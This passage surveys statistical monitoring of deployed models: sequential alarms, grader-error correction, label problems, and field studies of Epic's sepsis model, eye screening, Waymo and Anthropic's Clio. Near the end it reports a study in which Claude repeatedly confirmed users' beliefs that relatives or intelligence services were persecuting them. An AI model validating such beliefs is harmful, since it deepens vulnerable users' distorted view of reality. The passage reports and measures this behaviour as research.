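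Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated data with a true mean of 60% and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound performed as designed when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recomputed it after each new observation, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

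Their solution was a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a guarantee that covers all of them together. For a true value μ and intervals from L_t to U_t,

P(μ lies outside the interval at any time t) ≤ α.

The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but staff can look at them as often as they like. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when

lower bound on the current error > upper bound on the baseline error + tolerance.

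For example, if the baseline error is 10% with an upper bound of 12.5%, and the hospital tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the error in use passes 17.5%. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the monitoring continues. However, a rise of 6 points might never trigger an alarm.

In their tests on handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, some distortions that were obvious to the eye did little harm to performance. Only shifting the digit across the image consistently caused an alarm, though people would probably find that distortion the least troublesome. An alarm has to track errors rather than inputs to tell harmful distortions from harmless ones.

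Guarantees about false alarms are easy to get wrong. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper that treated intervals from a sliding window of recent data as a confidence sequence. Each interval was valid for its own window, but the chance of a false alarm still grew over time. For its main detector, the corrected version sets the alarm threshold near the top of the range of values produced by 50 streams without any shift. This is a practical alternative, but it covers only the length of time tested.

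When conditions may be changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since monitoring began, which can be slow to reflect a recent increase. If a model has a 10% error rate for its first 1,000 cases and 20% afterwards, the running average passes 15% only after another 1,000 cases.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, track the current error instead, with a method that works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the error rate is above the permitted limit ε. After t cases, its wealth is

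M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) · (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) · … · (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε)),

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λ is the stake, which may depend only on earlier cases. If the error rate is at or below the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. Statisticians call such a process a test martingale (or, where the bets may be unfavourable, a supermartingale).

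With a limit of 10% and a stake of 10/9, each error doubles wealth and each correct answer multiplies it by 8/9. For a false alarm risk of 5%, the alarm threshold is 20. If the true error rate is 20%, wealth grows by about 4.5% per case and typically reaches the threshold after about 70 cases. If the true rate is 13%, even the best constant stake takes about 650 cases on average to reach it, close to the 670 for a single test. Some runs take far longer.

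A long period of good performance can delay the alarm. If the model makes 10% errors for 500 cases before the rate rises to 20%, a monitor with a constant stake has lost nearly all its wealth and needs about 480 more cases to raise an alarm, instead of 70. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by basing the stake on recent cases and betting nothing while the recent error rate is below the limit. In their experiments, comparing the running average with the limit gave many false alarms. The betting methods kept false alarms within the guaranteed rate but reacted later.

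These guarantees limit false alarms but do not promise early detection. Delays are shorter when the harm is greater, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method. The guarantees also apply to only one monitor at a time, so a hospital that watches 20 patient groups separately, each with a 5% false alarm risk, needs a further correction.

Prinster and colleagues use similar bets to find out what kind of change has occurred. They rank each new prediction error among the errors on older labelled cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a bettor cannot profit from guessing them. Their method also gives more weight to older cases that resemble the new patients, which lets it adapt to a mild shift in inputs, while a second monitor watches the inputs alone. If only the second monitor reacts, the shift is probably harmless.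 If only the first one does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the new inputs may be too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work. (Earlier versions of the paper left out an assumption that the theory needs, and the current one includes it.)

Staff still have to find the cause. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented hospital where a sepsis model fails and the inputs look different from its training data. The hospital uses different monitoring equipment, and the patients haven't changed in the way the data suggest. Reweighting therefore doesn't help, and the solution is to recalibrate the measurements.

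### Combining a few labels with many model judgements

True labels are expensive, while an automated grader can judge thousands of cases cheaply and with some errors. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It takes the error rate that the grader reports on a large number of unlabelled cases, then corrects it using a small sample that people have labelled as well:

estimate = η · (grader's rate on unlabelled cases) + (true rate on labelled cases) − η · (grader's rate on labelled cases).

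The number η sets how much weight the grader gets. Suppose η = 1 and the grader marks 12% of 10,000 chatbot replies as wrong. People check another 200 random replies and find 20 wrong (10%), while the grader marks 26 of them as wrong (13%). The grader overcounts by 3 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 12% − 3% = 9%.

If the grader wrongly flagged 8 of the 200 replies and missed 2 errors, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the 200 labels alone. The 10,000 extra judgements therefore reduce the standard error by as much as about 150 more human labels would.

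The estimate is unbiased even if the grader is poor, because the labelled sample measures the grader's average mistake. This holds only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the same traffic as the unlabelled ones. If people check only replies that users complained about, the correction is wrong. A poor grader makes the estimate less precise, so analysts should lower η, and set it to zero if the grader is useless.

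Zhang and colleagues turned this estimator into a continuous monitor with a confidence sequence. The monitor needs at least one label in every round, a bounded error measure, and a value of η chosen from earlier data only. They tested it on a small language model that answered questions, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. After they introduced harder questions, the true error passed its limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the labels raised an alarm about 250 steps later. The combined method took about 229 steps with the weakest grader and about 170 with the strongest.

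Using 15 times as many cases shortened the delay by a third. That is a useful but modest gain for so many more cases, and even the faster alarm came long after the problem started. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their experiments, and a stricter limit would have meant longer delays.

### Correcting a grader's errors

Another approach is to measure a grader's error rates once and use them to correct its later results. Let θ be the true rate of failures. The grader's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of good replies that it passes. The share it flags overall is

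p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀).

With a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 99% and a true failure rate of 0.1%, the grader flags 0.09% + 0.999%, or about 1.1% of replies. Anyone who reports the raw figure overstates the problem elevenfold. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges the equation to get the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

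This gives back 0.1%, provided the grader's error rates are known exactly.

When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity causes a large error in the corrected failure rate. If the true specificity is 99% but the developer estimates 99.1%, the corrected failure rate is 0.2%, twice the true rate. If the estimate is 98.9%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. To estimate the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 good replies. It usually takes less work to check the flagged replies, of which about one in twelve is a real failure. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the grader missed.

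The correction works better for common errors, although it still needs a fair number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. If a grader recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and the system's true accuracy is about two thirds, the interval is about 16 percentage points wide when humans have checked 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. Having the grader score more answers will not narrow it much. They recommend starting with about ten human-checked examples of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

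Lee and colleagues also note that, unlike prediction-powered inference, their correction remains valid when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. A developer could then label one sample and reuse it for months.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this assumption can fail badly between models. The denominator of the correction, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how informative the grader is, from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect grader. For one grader, the values were 0.64 and 0.67 on mathematics answers from two models, close enough to make sharing its error rates reasonable. On biology answers from the same models, they were 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison that used shared error rates, the corrected result favoured the worse model with high confidence.

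Fiedler's study covers only a few models and subjects, but it gives a clear reason for caution when a company replaces its chatbot. Labels that people collected for the old version may no longer describe the grader's errors on the new one. The company has to label some of the new version's replies to find out, which cancels part of the saving.

### Late, selective and altered labels

All the methods that use labels assume that the labels are correct and come from the right cases. Delay is the simplest problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor accepts labels in late batches and keeps its false alarm guarantee, but the hospital finds out about a problem later.

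Delay can also bias the figures. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days of leaving hospital. Ten days after they leave, the only known outcomes are readmissions. If analysts count every case with a known outcome, it will look as though every patient was readmitted. They should count only patients whose 30 days have passed, including those who were readmitted early.

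While waiting for the real outcomes, a hospital can monitor a proxy. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, mention billing codes, laboratory results and earlier outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome. They add that proxies can be noisy and can become less reliable over time, so the hospital has to compare them with the real outcomes as those arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on proxy monitoring for risk decisions, presents sequential tests as the right theoretical basis but uses fixed thresholds in its evaluation.

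Selective labels are harder to deal with. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose our hospital runs confirmatory tests for sepsis only on patients the model flags. Of 1,000 patients, it tests the 170 flagged and finds 80 cases. It never learns about the 20 cases among the other 830, so the model appears to catch every case but catches only 80%. Collecting more labels in the same way would not help.

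The hospital could test a random tenth of the unflagged patients and count each case it finds as ten. On average, it would find two cases among 83 patients, which gives the correct estimate of 20 missed cases. With such small numbers, it could easily find none or four, so it would have to combine results over many months. Testing patients who seem well also costs money, and a bank may be even less willing to lend to people it expects to default. Weighting cannot recover the missing outcomes for a group in which nobody ever gets a label.

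Random sampling also can't undo performative effects, because treatment prompted by the alerts has already altered the labels.

Finally, the definition of the outcome can change. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose official criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. A model trained on the old definition could suddenly seem to fail even though neither the patients nor its predictions had changed. Similarly, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases under other conditions, such as pneumonia. Monitoring records should therefore include the definition used for each label.

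### The case for formal tests in medicine

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests that have stated error rates. They want each hospital to decide in advance how much decline in performance it will tolerate. The hospital would first test whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen, and then look for the patients most affected. They limit the proposal to predictive models and exclude language models.

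The demand for stated tolerances and error rates is sound, because without them staff can explain away any bad month or react to every random dip. The calculations above also show how easily a casual check can mislead.

The proposed order of tests is less convincing. If the first test looks only at inputs, it can miss a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and then nobody tests performance. Dolin and colleagues include a test for this change, but it needs labels. Given enough data, input tests may also flag almost everything, as they did for disks and computing jobs. A hospital that can obtain a steady random sample of labels would do better to test performance directly and use input tests to help explain a decline.

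"Label-efficient" is also more of an aim than an established feature of the proposal, since Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels as an open problem at several stages. They suggest active labelling and proxies, which help only under the conditions already described. They leave identifying the causes of failure to future work. This matters because a successful sepsis alert can lower the model's measured precision, and a formal test would then show a decline with high statistical confidence.

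Dolin and colleagues compare their approach with three others, including the rank-based betting methods that Prinster and colleagues extended. They criticise the betting methods for assuming that cases are exchangeable, which hospital data often violate, and for not separating a change in inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. The second criticism doesn't apply to Prinster and colleagues' version. The first is partly justified, but Dolin and colleagues' own tests assume that cases within each period are independent, which isn't true of patients on the same ward during an outbreak.

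The most practical problem is that a test may find no decline only because the sample was small. Dolin and colleagues describe their test for a decline as useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but it assumes that performance is acceptable unless the data show otherwise. With 100 labelled cases, a hospital has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%.

To show that a model still works, the hospital should reverse the test by assuming that accuracy is 87% or lower and requiring evidence that it is higher. If accuracy is still 90%, about 720 labelled cases give an 80% chance of passing. A hospital with too few labels would fail to show that its model is good enough, whereas it would probably pass the original test.

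## Field studies of deployed prediction and driving systems

The sepsis model in the earlier sections is invented, but hundreds of American hospitals use a real one made by Epic Systems. Epic's medical records software serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model gives each patient a new risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital sets the minimum score that triggers an alert.

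Researchers at several hospitals have compared these scores with what happened to the patients. Others have studied eye screening and self-driving cars in a similar way, by observing systems in ordinary use. Observation can reveal failures that a developer's tests missed, but it often leaves their cause unclear, because nobody assigned people at random to have the system or go without it. (Randomised trials do this.)

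### The first Epic model

In the best-known of these studies, published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

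With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had often found those cases already. Only 183 of the flagged patients, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the difference between claimed and measured accuracy to Epic identifying sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dating its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, since Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

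The result extends beyond Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of the model, covering more than 900,000 cases, and reports an AUROC of 0.65. But chance explains very little of the variation between the results, so the average is a poor guide to how the model performs at any one hospital.

### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

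Suppose a patient arrives at 8:00. At noon a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, and at 13:00 a nurse gives antibiotics. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 15:00. The model's score is 4 until noon, 9 after the antibiotics and 20 by the evening. With a threshold of 6, the model predicts sepsis two hours before onset, but the prediction adds nothing to what the doctor already suspected at noon.

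Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They calculated the model's performance three times on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, each time discarding more of the late scores. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis.

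| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all patients developed sepsis, so flagging patients at random would have done as well as the model in the last row. The middle row shows the usual way to evaluate such a model, which leaves out everything after onset. That isn't enough to make the evaluation fair, because clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the criteria were met in 85% of the sepsis cases.

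The model also had less information early in a stay. To check how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they discarded the later scores, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early information therefore probably explains much of the decline, and reliance on clinicians' decisions probably explains some of the rest.

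In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn that the difference between two rows doesn't measure the contribution of clinical judgment, because discarding scores also changes which patients remain and how many of them develop sepsis. They also distinguish a model's reliance on clinical judgment from ordinary data leakage, in which a model uses information from the future. The blood culture order was already in the record when the model used it, so a check for leakage would not detect the problem.

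Clinicians' actions can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results or vital signs. These models did almost as well as published models that used the full record.

### The updated model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed this version at four health systems from the day each switched it on. They recorded 227,091 visits and stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. To compare the sites, they chose a threshold for each that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

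| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

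The second row shows the most encouraging result. Excluding scores recorded after clinicians had acted hardly changed the AUROC, so the new version seems able to identify patients at risk before their doctors order anything. Epic gave the researchers its own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 in a video meeting, and this time the outside results were similar.

The model still raises many false alarms. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases.

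Part of the apparent improvement in AUROC since 2021, from 0.63 to between 0.82 and 0.92, comes from the choice of patients. The 2021 study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the new one includes people who visited the emergency department and went home, who are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. The old version, running silently on the same patients as the new one, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site.

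Use of the model may also have inflated its measured accuracy. The study counted a case as sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders in a doubtful case could therefore have caused the case to be counted as sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think this effect was small. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version. Two studies of the updated model in silent operation, where alerts could not influence anyone, also found AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.89, but they were done at other hospitals, so the comparison is rough.

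### One model, several accuracy figures

The first of those silent studies was at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the same 31,951 stays in two ways. The usual method uses only each patient's highest score, and it produced the AUROC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues then checked hour by hour, for each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and false alerts rose to 24 for every true one.

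The usual method makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score from the whole stay, but half of these patients left within five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse who receives the alerts one at a time will experience.

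Still, 0.62 is probably too low for many hospitals. Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients. Wong and colleagues studied four sites that had tuned it to theirs, and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 when they evaluated individual scores over the next 12 hours. The Tufts method is also a harder test because it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay.

The two teams differ on how to handle false alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, apparently because an early false alarm could suppress a later correct one. A hospital would have to weigh fewer interruptions against that risk, and could measure both on its own records before changing its alerts.

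The measured performance of a sepsis model also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the updated model silently on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition most common in research, 0.94 under the one the US government uses to judge hospital quality, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

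Their data also show how much patients who are easy to classify can raise the AUROC. In about 68% of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Under the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted to hospital. Dutta and colleagues found no sign of declining performance, though they followed the model for less than six months.

### Why hospitals differ

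Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the updated model did better at Emory and MetroHealth. More of the sepsis cases there began in the emergency department, and such cases are easier to predict. Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres with more complicated patients. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they can run a blood count. The four sites differed in all these ways, and each had tuned its own copy of the model, so nobody can tell from these data how much each factor contributed.

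The old version showed a similar pattern. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Butler and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Subasri and colleagues, note that even hospitals in the same region may differ greatly in staffing, equipment and data collection.

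A poor result at a new hospital can therefore mean that the model is faulty or that the patients are unlike those it learned from. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations by grouping the new patients by how closely they resemble the original ones. Using Dutch records, they applied this method to a model that predicts death after a heart valve procedure. In some settings the model performed poorly overall but as well as in development for certain groups of patients, while in others it performed acceptably overall but poorly for a subgroup.

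Local habits are another possible cause. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) used old intensive care records to test whether models predict better when given data on when and how often staff measured a patient. These data raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876 for later patients at the hospital where the model was trained, but made no clear difference at 204 other hospitals (0.819 without them and 0.818 with them). They did help a model trained on records from many hospitals, even at hospitals outside its training data, so the first model may have learned one hospital's routine.

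### Eye screening in ordinary clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Google developed a model that detects it in photographs of the back of the eye. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using the system. They found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. One difficulty was that the system could not grade some photographs.

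An accuracy figure for graded photographs excludes patients whose photographs the system cannot grade. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 patients have disease that needs treatment. The system cannot grade the photographs of 200 patients, 10 of whom have the disease. It detects 36 of the other 40 cases, so its measured detection rate is 90%. The clinic refers all 200 ungraded patients to a distant specialist, and half of them go. If that half includes 5 of the 10 with the disease, the programme as a whole finds 41 of 50 cases, or 82%, and 95 people without the disease make the trip unnecessarily. A developer who tested the system only on clear photographs would not have found the lower detection rate or the unnecessary trips.

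Once screening is under way, people can regrade a random sample of the photographs that the software passes as healthy. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an evaluation of other automated systems, based on 20,258 consecutive screenings in England. The evaluation supported replacing the first human grader with software, as long as people assessed every positive result and a random 10% of the negative ones.

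Such a 10% sample avoids selective labels but can still be too small to estimate rare errors precisely. If the software passes 10,000 patients and regraders find 2 missed cases among 1,000 of them, the best estimate is 20 missed cases in total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 72.

### Disengagements and crash reports

Companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads have had to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stops driving or a human takes over. Lin and colleagues point out that the state describes the reports as records of each company's own activity and never meant them for comparisons, such as ranking companies by disengagements per mile.

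A company that tests on quiet roads will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in city traffic. A company can also tell its drivers to take over as soon as they are unsure, which is safer but increases the number of disengagements. The reports left out testing on private roads, in simulation and outside the state. California has since adopted rules that require additional safety information, so reports from different years are also difficult to compare.

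Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Lin and colleagues consider these reports useful for noticing incidents. But early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports may describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. The reports also don't include exposure, the number of miles in which a crash could have happened.

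An invented example shows why counts alone cannot rank two companies.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 79 | 42 |
| Miles driven | 30 million | 10 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| City streets | 40 crashes in 4 million miles (10.0 per million) | 40 crashes in 8 million miles (5.0 per million) |
| Freeways | 39 crashes in 26 million miles (1.5 per million) | 2 crashes in 2 million miles (1.0 per million) |

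Company B has fewer crashes than Company A, but A has fewer per mile. A drives mostly on freeways, where all drivers crash less often. On city streets, A crashes twice as often as B, a difference too large for chance to explain. On freeways, B has had too few crashes for a useful comparison. The ranking has changed twice, although every number in the table is correct, and it could change again if B's city driving was all in good weather.

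### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

In 2024, Kusano and colleagues used mileage data from Waymo's driverless taxi service to compare its crash rates over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with benchmarks for human driving. They reported lower crash rates for Waymo. Lin and colleagues regard this kind of study as stronger evidence than disengagement or crash reports because it relates crashes to the amount of driving.

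The distance was enough to study injuries but not deaths. At the US rates mentioned earlier, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.08 deaths in 7.14 million miles, so the absence of deaths would be almost no evidence of safety. They would be expected to cause five or six injuries, so a much lower number would be meaningful evidence. Waymo's cars have since driven many times as far, which allows comparisons of rarer outcomes.

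Driving more miles does not correct for an unsuitable human benchmark. Lin and colleagues cite a checklist for such studies, which includes matching the types of crash and allowing for geography, road type and operating conditions. People often don't report a scraped bumper, while an automated car's sensors may record every contact, so counting all contacts would make the automated system look worse than it is. Including human crashes on icy roads, where the automated cars never drive, would make it look better.

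### Four mismatches and an evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues describe four ways accurate data can fail to support a claim about a deployed system. They focus on driving, but the sepsis studies contain an example of each.

| Mismatch | Driving | Sepsis prediction | What evaluators should state |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Disengagements used as a measure of safety | Predicting a diagnosis that doctors already suspect, used as a measure of early warning | The ability in question, and why the measured outcome represents it |
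| Exposure | Crashes without mileage | False alarms per patient or per score | The opportunities over which they count events |
| Conditions | Freeways compared with city streets | Admitted patients compared with all emergency visitors | The people, places and conditions that the claim covers |
| Who records | Companies with unequal access to crash information | Sepsis counted only where clinicians ordered tests and treatment | How events enter the data, who can see them and who chose the comparison |

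The last column is what Lin and colleagues call an evaluation contract, a written statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. Evaluators should begin with the claim and then decide what data they need. For example, a hospital might want to know whether Epic's model warns its staff of sepsis before they suspect it. The contract would require evaluators to use scores from before the first relevant order, count false alarms per nursing shift, study admitted patients on named wards, and have doctors review some records of patients who never received antibiotics.

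Lin and colleagues have proposed the contract but not tested it, and they say its usefulness outside driving needs further study. A company could still choose a flattering benchmark, but the contract would make that choice visible. This could have helped with Epic's original figures, because a hospital that had read that "onset" meant the moment a clinician intervened might well have questioned the purpose of the alert.

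The organisation with the best data often has the most to gain from a good result. Outsiders cannot reconstruct Waymo's comparison from public crash reports, because the reports do not include mileage. Lin and colleagues would still let operators take part, since many evaluations would be impossible without them. They recommend openness about data and methods, outside audits, controlled access to the data and, where possible, independent replication.

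Epic's model was easier to check, even though its workings are proprietary. Hospitals had the scores, the outcomes and the time of every order in their own records, so they could test it without relying on Epic's analysis. Kamran and colleagues needed the Michigan hospital's stored times for blood culture orders to find that the model's best predictions came after doctors had acted. Lin and colleagues conclude that developers and regulators should plan before deployment how a system will be evaluated.

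## Usage records, user reports and incidents from deployed language models

Developers of general-purpose language models don't foresee many of the ways people will use them, so they cannot plan an evaluation around one purpose, as a hospital can for its sepsis model. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, therefore ask for information instead of prescribing outcomes. They want companies that supply such models to disclose who receives them, and companies that build products on them to evaluate the effects on users. Some of this information already exists in developers' usage records, user complaints and incident reports.

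### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic stores far more conversations with its assistant, Claude, than its staff could read, and many contain private details. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system in which language models read the conversations and analysts normally see only descriptions of large groups of them.

1. **Extract attributes.** A program counts simple things such as the number of turns. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private information.
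2. **Group similar answers.** Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then picks k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. **Describe the groups.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary.
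4. **Filter.** Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
5. **Build a hierarchy.** A model sorts thousands of small groups into broader ones that an analyst can browse.

For example, Clio put a request for a marketing video caption in a group about social media captions. That group belonged to a larger one about social media content, which belonged to one about digital marketing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

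Grouping conversations can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Using Clio, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them. Safety investigations like this one have weaker privacy protections because Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final filter, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to accounts.

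### How far to trust the summaries

Tamkin and colleagues checked several stages of the process.

| Question | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do summaries match the conversations? | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as possibly harmful | 96% accurate |
| Do conversations belong in their groups? | 5,904 assignments | About 3% did not clearly belong |
| Can Clio recover known topics? | 19,476 invented conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages | 94% correct, against 5% for guessing |
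| Can it recover known harmful topics? | 19,488 invented conversations on 18 topics | 84% correct |
| Does private information get through? | 5,000 real conversations | Found in about 10% of conversations, 1.5% of their summaries and no group descriptions |

The 94% result is limited evidence that Clio can find the unexpected, because the researchers gave it the list of 20 topics and asked it to assign its small groups to them. When Clio had to create its own broad categories, most were sensible, but it put many geopolitics questions into a category that also covered technology problems. The test conversations were also probably tidier than real ones, because Claude wrote them.

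The privacy results come from an automated checker that was 98% accurate on a separate test. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are difficult for a system that produces free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information could be extracted from Clio's output. An audit of ordinary conversations provides little evidence about such a deliberate attack.

Clio is also poor at finding rare events because it discards small groups. It could miss a single case of extreme misuse, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent. It doesn't show what users intended or what they did after closing the chat. The published results leave out business customers, so they describe only part of Claude's use.

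### Influence on users' beliefs and decisions

Some properties of a chatbot depend on the user as much as on the model. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

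About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In one group of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

The rate varied widely between uses. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A test set that matched the overall mix of traffic would therefore contain few of the conversations where these problems are most common.

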